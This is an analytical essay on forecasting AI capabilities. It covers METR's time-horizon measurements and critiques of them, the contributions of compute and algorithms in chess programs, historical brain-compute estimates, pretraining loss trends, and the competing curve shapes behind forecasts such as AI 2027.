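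The models did worse where the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain part of this, because it works best where software can check an answer at once, and nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was worth starting. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

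We can roughly check two earlier forecasts against METR's November figure of 27 hours. Extending the 207-day trend from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about 13 hours for November 2026, about half of what METR found. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance of less than 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. If we take the 27 hours at face value, the forecast was close and she was too quick to doubt it, though the new tasks make the comparison imperfect.

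### The same method on other benchmarks

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks to find out whether its own tasks were unusual. Apart from driving, where progress was slowest, the benchmarks fell into two groups. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or using websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate.

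Inaccurate mouse clicks may help explain the short horizons. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, had traced 75 per cent of failures to them. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure and don't have to aim a mouse, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

These estimates are much rougher than METR's main results. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both h and β, so for those METR assumed a β of 0.6 and looked for the h that would produce the score. The result can be far off when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task. The human times were often estimates too. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself.

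A horizon is informative only if longer tasks are harder, so the method fails on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of skill. A question about a long video may concern only a few moments in it, so the extra footage doesn't add steps to the work. Price was no better a measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where o1's success had no significant relation to what the jobs paid.

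METR found exponential or faster growth in every field for which it could estimate a trend, but acknowledged that the fields weren't a fair sample of work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost absent. People may tend to build benchmarks in fields that are about to see progress, which would make growth look faster than it is across the economy. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

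### How far the estimates could be off

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. If METR's engineers took twice as long on every task as typical professionals would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic scale, the line would move up by one doubling and keep its slope. Even an error of a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered in the reanalysis described earlier, would move a forecast date by only about four months at the current pace, because it equals 1.2 doublings.

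The same reanalysis counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. This raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14 per cent.

Errors that grow or shrink with task length matter more, because they change the slope of the trend line. If METR gave the harder tasks to its best engineers, the times for those tasks are too short, and true growth is faster than the published figure. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Kwa and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified suggest how large such effects can be. People had estimated the task lengths for that benchmark, and the doubling time came out at about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect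 that the estimates were too low for the easier tasks in particular, which would stretch the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

Nguyen and Fithian examined the fitted curve. They related task difficulty to the time humans take, using a flexible curve that can only rise or stay flat and is the same for every AI system. They found that this curve was flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

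They tested their curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth. Their curves were more accurate than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The gain came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's generation. The different curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction hardly changes recent horizons. But it means that some of the large increases in horizon in 2023 and 2024 required less improvement than proportionally equal increases since.

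They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that tasks longer than 30 hours might be only slightly harder than those in the present set, or much harder, and that the existing data can't settle which. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found a similar problem on the time axis. Four reasonable statistical models fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, a much larger error than the other checks suggest for the 50% horizons.

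### Benchmark hours and working hours

None of these checks shows whether a 27-hour task in METR's set resembles 27 hours of somebody's job. Nathan Witkin addressed that question in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026. He observes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the tasks behind it are software exercises.

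Replying to readers of Transformer, Witkin also rejected the idea that the other benchmarks confirm the trend. He argued that they share METR's faults: annotators guessed many of the task lengths, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models specifically to do well on them. This is a fair objection to treating the nine benchmarks as independent tests, but a weaker one to the main trend, because METR timed people on most of its tasks and found the same exponential growth on those tasks. However, METR also relied mostly on estimates for the longest tasks, on which current horizons depend.

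METR's own data support part of the complaint about realism. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved about equally fast on both kinds, with no plateau on the messier tasks.

METR also tested AI agents on a few real jobs from its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 27-hour horizon would mean 1.5 to 5.4 hours for somebody who already knows the project. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that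 no program can score. The agents did substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon further. With a β of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours and a 99% horizon of 8 minutes. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few faulty ones. As with self-driving cars, the reliability needed depends on how serious a failure would be. An employer can tolerate a 50% success rate if the result is quick to check and a second attempt takes little time or money.

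The most direct challenge came from the writer Ramez Naam on 21 November 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on their own staff's work. METR hadn't measured the models, so Naam converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons. At 80 per cent success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The horizons forecast in AI 2027, a scenario that assumed doublings would keep getting faster, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

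Naam also extended the trend for the best models to 1 September and got 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. But 26.7 hours is far above anything METR has measured at 80 per cent success. The 27 hours it reported in November are for 50 per cent success. Dividing by five to estimate the 80 per cent horizon gives 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is therefore about right for METR's measurements, while much of the ratio of 133 comes from the extrapolation.

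Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. If 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling, a 33-fold error would require a mistake of about 25 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The conversion may be inaccurate, but it is unlikely to be off by that much.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratio of 133, which compares the companies' internal results with the best models anywhere, but not the ratio of 33, for which Naam used the same model on both sides. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, which removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

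The third reply, that some real tasks are impossible, is much stronger. People at work ask for things that can't be done or that they haven't described properly, while METR removes faulty tasks from its set. If 15 per cent of requests of every length are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the possible ones to succeed at 80 per cent overall. That means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 on possible requests, which, with a β of 0.6, cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, though the agent is no less able. If 20 per cent are impossible, an agent can reach 80 per cent only by never failing at a possible one. With 15 per cent impossible, the 50% horizon would shrink by only about a third, so a comparison at 50 per cent success would be a fairer test.

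Familiarity with the work could account for much of the remaining gap. If the companies' staff judged task lengths by how long they would need themselves, their estimates would be subject to the gap between contractors and maintainers, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. That gap and a modest share of impossible requests are enough to produce a factor of 33. In that case, Naam's comparison is mostly consistent with METR's caveats. It is still a useful correction for anyone who reads the chart as a measure of how much of an engineer's day AI can take over.

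The most important question for a forecaster is whether the gap is constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace AI would reach a given horizon on real work 18 months later than on the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. If that continued, the benchmark curve could not be used to predict reliably when AI will reach a given horizon on real work. But four months at one company are too little to establish a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues also found equal progress on messy and tidy tasks, though only up to early 2025 and within their own task set.

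### From 27 hours to a work-year

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, that is 2.6 doublings away. AI would get there in September 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in about June 2028 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Even the later date is at the very start of their range.

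A work-year of 2,000 hours is log₂(2,000/27), or 6.2, doublings away.

| Time from November 2026 | Horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1 work-year | 240 hours |
| 43 months | 53 work-years | 1 work-year |
| 10 years | 146 million work-years | 2,000 work-years |

Task length is forecast to reach one work-year in about October 2028 at the faster growth rate and in mid-2030 at the slower one, a difference of less than two years. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting value would shift these dates by even less. After ten years, the two forecasts of task length differ by a factor of about 75,000.

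A work-year is still a meaningful unit, since an engineer can spend a year on one project and an employer knows what that costs. But tasks that long would be hard to time. Timing just two people on a single 2,000-hour task would take 4,000 hours of skilled work, more than METR used for all the tasks in the original study. METR would have to estimate the lengths of such tasks, as it already does for most tasks longer than eight hours.

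At about 40 work-years, the length of a career, timing one person becomes impossible even in principle. The faster line reaches that length in the spring of 2030. Teams carry out larger projects, but a team's hours aren't equivalent to one person's. A hundred engineers don't finish in a week what one engineer finishes in two years, because some steps have to wait for others and people spend time explaining their work to one another. The length of a task would therefore depend on the team's size and organisation, and the same AI system would have different horizons depending on the team chosen.

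METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. In what METR considers a long task, later steps depend on what the worker has learned from earlier ones, as in debugging a complicated system. No one has ever set or finished a single task as long as the 146 million work-years in the table. All the workers in the United States together do about that much work in a year, but nearly all of it is separate work by people who never need each other's results.

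## The growth in computing power and research behind the curves

Chess programs and language models improve because people run them on faster machines, write better algorithms, collect more data and spend more money. Forecasters can plot progress against time only because these inputs have grown at fairly steady rates, which makes the date a proxy for all of them. The proxy fails when an input suddenly grows faster, as happened in Go when DeepMind started working on it, or when an input runs short.

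A simple sum separates computing from everything else:

yearly gain = (gain per tenfold increase in compute × yearly growth in compute) + the rest

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. The sum counts growth in compute in powers of ten, so growth of 38 per cent a year counts as 0.14, because 10^0.14 is 1.38. The rest includes better algorithms, more data and anything else that raises performance without more compute.

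### Elo points per tenfold increase in compute

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated how chess performance rose with compute, using programs dating from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 came from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play one another. They measured compute as the number of positions a program examined per second. In a straight-line fit to 31 observations, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points.

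The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while their compute grew by 38 per cent a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase, the growth in compute was associated with 33.9 points a year, or 90 per cent of the total gain, leaving 3.7 points for other factors. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Elo points gained a year | Years to gain 400 points |
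|---|---|---|
| 38% (0.14 powers of ten) | 37.6 | 10.6 |
| 17% (0.07 powers of ten) | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| None | 3.7 | 108 |

If the logarithm of compute grew half as fast, the gain would fall to about 21 points a year, and a forecast based on the old trend would be almost nine years too early.

For Go, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power. The near match with chess means little, because they had to convert ranks and handicap stones into Elo ratings. The computing power used by Go programs almost doubled every year after 1990, which accounts for about 71 points a year. The programs gained an average of 84 points a year, though that average includes years back to the 1970s.

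They found the same pattern outside games. Each time the American weather service's computing power grew tenfold, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In all these fields, exponential growth in compute produced roughly linear gains.

### Old programs on new machines

Grace attributed much more of the progress to algorithms. Across the six areas in her 2013 report, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, which makes them a third to a half of all progress. She estimated the algorithmic gains by subtracting what faster hardware should have contributed from the total gain.

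That subtraction is very uncertain for chess. Most of the estimates Grace collected for the gain from doubling the hardware are between 30 and 60 points. If compute grows by 38 per cent a year, it doubles every 2.2 years, so hardware would account for between 14 and 28 of the 50 points a year in her data. The gain also depends on how strong the program already is. In the 1970s, one of the creators of the chess program Belle ran matches between versions of it that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Searching one move further takes about six times the speed, and it added 200 points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000 but less above that.

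A more direct test is to run a modern program on an old machine. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, limited Stockfish 8 to the computing power of a 1997 home computer. Its rating fell from 3,400 to about 3,000, still higher than any human's. He estimated that Stockfish 8 running on a 1994 machine would have matched Kasparov, three years before Deep Blue did so with a supercomputer.

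The reverse test runs an old program on a newer machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors became about eight times faster in those years, which added 189 rating points to the old program, but it needed 32 times the compute to match the new one. Hippke divided the 189 points by the difference between the two versions, which was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, and attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the progress to compute.

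This probably overstates compute's contribution. Both differences come from games on equal hardware, so they exclude the benefit of faster machines. Adding that benefit, 189 points, to the smaller difference, 379 points, gives a full gain of 568 points over the eight years, and compute accounts for a third of it. With the larger difference, compute's share is 23 per cent.

A comparison over a longer period also came out at 23 per cent. Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the mid-1990s, drew 18 and won none of its 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. Those results put Rebel at 2,689 points, up from 2,415 on a Pentium of its time, with almost 200 times as much calculation per move. The gain is about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, half of what Thompson and colleagues found.

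### Why the estimates disagree

If a line is fitted to ratings and compute alone, its slope also includes the effect of everything else that improved ratings as compute grew. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 121 points by itself and better algorithms add 17 points a year. Compute takes about seven years to grow tenfold, and in that time algorithms add another 121 points. The fitted line would show 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same as in the chess data, even though hardware and algorithms had contributed equally. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

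Compute and algorithms also affect each other. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third depends on both inputs, as some hypothetical ratings show.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| New program | 2,300 | 2,700 |

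The total gain is 700 points. If the computer is upgraded first, it adds 200 points and the new program then adds 500. If the program is upgraded first, it adds 300 and the new computer then adds 400. Both ways of dividing the credit are correct, because 200 of the points appear only when the new program runs on the new computer.

Training methods for language models can also help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that tested it only on small runs would barely notice the benefit.

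Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Stockfish 8 could have beaten most grandmasters on a 1994 computer, but nobody could have written it in 1994, partly because programmers refine modern chess programs by running enormous numbers of test games on fast machines.

If compute growth slows and algorithms keep improving as before, the controlled tests give the better estimate. If half of the 33.9 points are credited to algorithms, halving compute's growth would leave about 29 points a year instead of 21. If algorithms improve mainly because researchers have ever more compute, the estimate of 21 points is closer.

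### Moravec's and Kurzweil's brain estimates

The most famous long-range forecasts in AI assumed that the speed of progress depends on hardware. In his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Hans Moravec started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines that powerful, and humanlike robots, in the 2020s.

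Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, because he thought computing per dollar was already doubling every year and would double ever faster. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person. He dated the singularity, when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence, to 2045.

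Moravec was roughly right about hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,600 (about $900 in 1999 money), performs about 8 × 10^13 arithmetic operations a second. Those operations aren't quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but the total is close to his 10^14. Kurzweil's figure is about 240 times higher than the card's, a gap of nearly eight doublings, so his hardware forecast was much too early.

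Neither forecast helps much in predicting when machines would become intelligent. Cheap computers that match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power have been on sale for four years, but humanlike robots haven't followed. The AI systems that now prove open conjectures run in data centres, not on a single graphics card. Estimates of how fast the brain calculates also leave out the computation needed to train a machine to do the same things. The method is imprecise even for forecasting hardware. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the 200-fold gap between the two brain estimates shifts the forecast by about 15 years.

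Kurzweil's dates for intelligence have held up better than his date for hardware. In early 2026, the Metaculus community forecast AGI for 2033, only four years after his date of 2029. He may be nearly right about the date for partly wrong reasons, because computing prices fell more slowly than he predicted and companies made up for it by spending far more than $1,000 on computing.

### Power, chips and money

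That spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Suppose the largest AI site costs $40 billion and draws one gigawatt of power, and that chips deliver 40 per cent more computing per dollar and per watt each year. Compute for the largest training runs has grown fourfold a year, and to keep up that pace a company would need 2.86 times as much money and power every year. After five years, a single site would cost $7.6 trillion and draw 190 gigawatts, almost two-fifths of average US electricity use. Chipmakers would have to expand at a similar pace, but a new factory takes years to build.

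A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the recent growth in training compute would last until 2026, when companies would complete their first one-gigawatt sites. *METR Time Horizons* says the growth could last a few years longer, but that continuing it after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Some people at AI laboratories therefore expected AGI either during the present build-up or much later, after many years of small gains in efficiency.

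Spending can also fall because people lose interest. The cost of the computers that ran the best chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since.

A slowdown in compute growth could greatly slow the rise of METR's curve. Before 2024, compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. If compute drove all of the growth in horizons, halving compute's logarithmic growth rate would lengthen their doubling time from seven months to fourteen. But horizons have since grown about tenfold a year without a matching acceleration in compute, so something else must have contributed.

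### A one-time boost from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a leading candidate. Companies had used little compute for it, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. If that proportion rises to 10 per cent after one year and 100 per cent after two, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold a year. After that, it can't grow much faster than total compute, and progress slows.

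*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown based on this argument. Even if the slowdown came, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, putting AI roughly two years ahead of that trend. The commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated a lasting gain of less than a year, and thought that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5.

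Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up a year after OpenAI's. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research. Since each company has sped up only once, nostalgebraist suspects that both got the same boost from reinforcement learning.

It is hard to be sure that reinforcement learning was the cause. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more of it at about the same time as they let models write out their reasoning and gave them more compute per question. However, more compute per question would also be a temporary source of growth if companies can't keep increasing it at the same rate.

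The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in the 50% horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought that growth in 80% horizons had already returned to its earlier pace after o3, but METR's method doesn't estimate 80% horizons independently of 50% horizons.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Two days after METR published its November results, OpenAI released evidence that another source of progress, pretraining, had sped up. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, and that later techniques mostly make use of it. He reports the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

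The loss barely changed for years. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. The loss then fell sharply, starting with GPT-5.3. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for the years before the break in February 2026, the loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's level to the level at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, compared with less than one year at the new rate.

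Standard scaling laws would have led a forecaster to expect the opposite. They describe loss as

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. Starting from 0.50 above it, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.054 and the second by only 0.048. When compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the loss should therefore fall a little less each year. A sevenfold acceleration requires much faster growth in compute, much better algorithms or both.

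The steep fall in 2026 could also be partly measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the average loss per token. But that change came almost two years before the fall, so it can't explain it. Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time.

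A more serious objection is that OpenAI may have been catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), it was common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is enough time for another large training run, since outsiders think the biggest ones take three to four months. So OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research and used idle computing capacity, all within a few months.

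This explanation fits the timing of the break and the long flat stretch before it. It implies that the rapid fall will end once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Lorica reports that Pachocki instead thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. The record covers less than a year since the break, too little to show which view is right.

Even a temporary gain in pretraining could explain why the expected slowdown from reinforcement learning hasn't shown up. If gains from reinforcement learning were fading in 2026, better pretraining may have made up for the loss, leaving METR's curve about as steep as before. Forecasters who expected the curve to flatten would then have been wrong even though they correctly predicted that gains from reinforcement learning would fade.

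## Extending a fitted curve by years or decades

A forecaster who knows the past scores and how fast the inputs are growing still has to choose a shape for the curve. Most choose one of three. The exponential curve used so far starts at y₀ and doubles every T years:

y = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

It keeps rising for ever, but it never reaches infinity. Logistic growth starts out almost the same and levels off at a ceiling K:

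y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Here r is the growth rate the quantity would have if there were no ceiling. Hyperbolic growth follows

y = A / (t* − t)

where A is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity becomes infinite at the date t*. If the first doubling takes a year, that happens after only two years.

Forecasters often use a curve similar to a hyperbola that accelerates more slowly, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. The table compares it with the other two shapes. In all three, the quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

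| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 9 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 12 | 98 | 4,096 | infinite since year 10 |

With a few noisy measurements from the first three years, it would be hard to tell which curve was right. Six years later, the highest forecast is about 45,000 times the lowest.

### Ceilings that early data can't show

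A logistic curve's proportional growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where y is the quantity, K is its ceiling and r is the growth rate when y is close to zero. The quantity still grows at 99 per cent of r when it is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and at 95 per cent of r when it is at 5 per cent. Its growth rate does not fall to half of r until it reaches half the ceiling.

Suppose two forecasters agree on today's value, but one thinks the ceiling is 100 times higher and the other 20 times. The growth rates they expect to see today differ by only about 4 per cent. Real measurements are much less precise than that. For example, Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval for the doubling time of METR's horizon ran from 166 to 240 days.

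METR says it didn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons partly because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. It tried a straight line and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either. METR also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because growth hasn't slowed. The lack of slowing rules out a ceiling close to present values, but not one a few doublings away. If horizons were now at 5 per cent of their ceiling and doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach half of it in about 15 months, with almost no sign of the ceiling in today's data.

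The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, to predict when AI would reach 1.5, its estimate for the best human. It assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that moving the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that all of these ceilings are above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5. When titotal, a computational physicist, estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve had almost reached it already, but titotal didn't believe that result either.

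The ceiling of a fitted curve usually has to come from knowledge of the task. Felten, for example, estimated the highest possible chess rating from how often players make mistakes.

### From one saturated test to the next

Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so their curves always flatten, whether or not AI is still improving. Suppose ability rises by 1.5 units a year, and a system's score on a test is 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))), the Epoch Capabilities Index formula with a slope of 1. Test A has a difficulty of 3 and test B has a difficulty of 7.5.

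| Year | Ability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 82% | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 95% | 18% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 99% | 50% |
| 6 | 9 | 100% | 82% |

The same steady progress seems almost to stop after year 4 to someone who watches only test A, but looks like a new surge to someone who switches to test B in year 3. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so developers have to keep switching, and charts of raw scores show one steep climb after another.

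To join the tests into one long curve, forecasters need systems with intermediate scores on both. In year 3 one system scores 82 per cent on A and 5 per cent on B, from which the formula gives a gap in difficulty of about 4.5 units. If test B has 100 questions, the system answered five correctly. Three correct answers instead of five would widen the estimated gap by 0.5 units, or a third of a year's progress. Every join adds an error like this, so a long chain contains many of them.

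Faulty questions and guessing also narrow the range of scores a model can get. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, are probably flawed, so scores saturate at 90 to 95 per cent. For its index based on WeirdML, Epoch AI subtracts the score a guesser would get and divides by the achievable range. On a test where guessing earns 25 per cent and flaws cap the score at 95 per cent, a raw score of 60 per cent becomes 50 per cent.

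A new test may also measure something slightly different from the old one. When METR revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell by almost a fifth without any new models.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) describes Ray Kurzweil's long exponential as an envelope around a series of S-curves, with a new technology taking over each time an old one flattens. On this view, one flattening curve doesn't mean that progress is over. This is a bolder way to join curves than linking successive benchmarks, because test-writers can usually produce a harder exam when they need one, but nobody can be sure of producing a better technology on time.

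### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A separate model supported the story by forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

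The simpler version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in 2025 until it reaches a threshold. One modeller, Eli Lifland, set the threshold at ten years and another set it at a month and a half. They gave about 45 per cent of the weight to a superexponential curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

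4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months. titotal notes that this figure doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the threshold for a superhuman coder were a trillion years, the curve would still cross that threshold before the end of 2029.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If the pace of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, a system with a much shorter horizon would also be doubling more slowly, and the whole curve would shift to a later date. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but the date still depends on the present doubling time and the factor by which that time shrinks with each doubling, and the factor is mostly guesswork. If the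 first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months with a factor of 0.95 and after 15 months with a factor of 0.7. Lifland tried to estimate the factor from his own experience of coding projects. He got 0.93 by comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 0.7 by comparing tasks that take weeks with tasks that take years.

Past data don't help much in choosing which curve to extend. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points and could hardly see a difference in how well they fitted. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

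The case for acceleration therefore depends on two general arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a curve can get from 15 minutes to infinity in a finite time only by growing faster than exponentially. titotal finds an infinite horizon absurd, because people could accomplish almost anything given enough time. AI Futures Project answers that the horizon only compares AI with people, and that an AI could match people at everything they can do without being able to do everything.

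METR's measure would break down in this way for I. J. Good's machine. But the argument doesn't establish when the curve would start to bend. The group accepts that growth could conceivably stay exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people at the longest tasks. The curve would also bend partly because METR measures tasks in human time. By contrast, the group expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially, without going to infinity.

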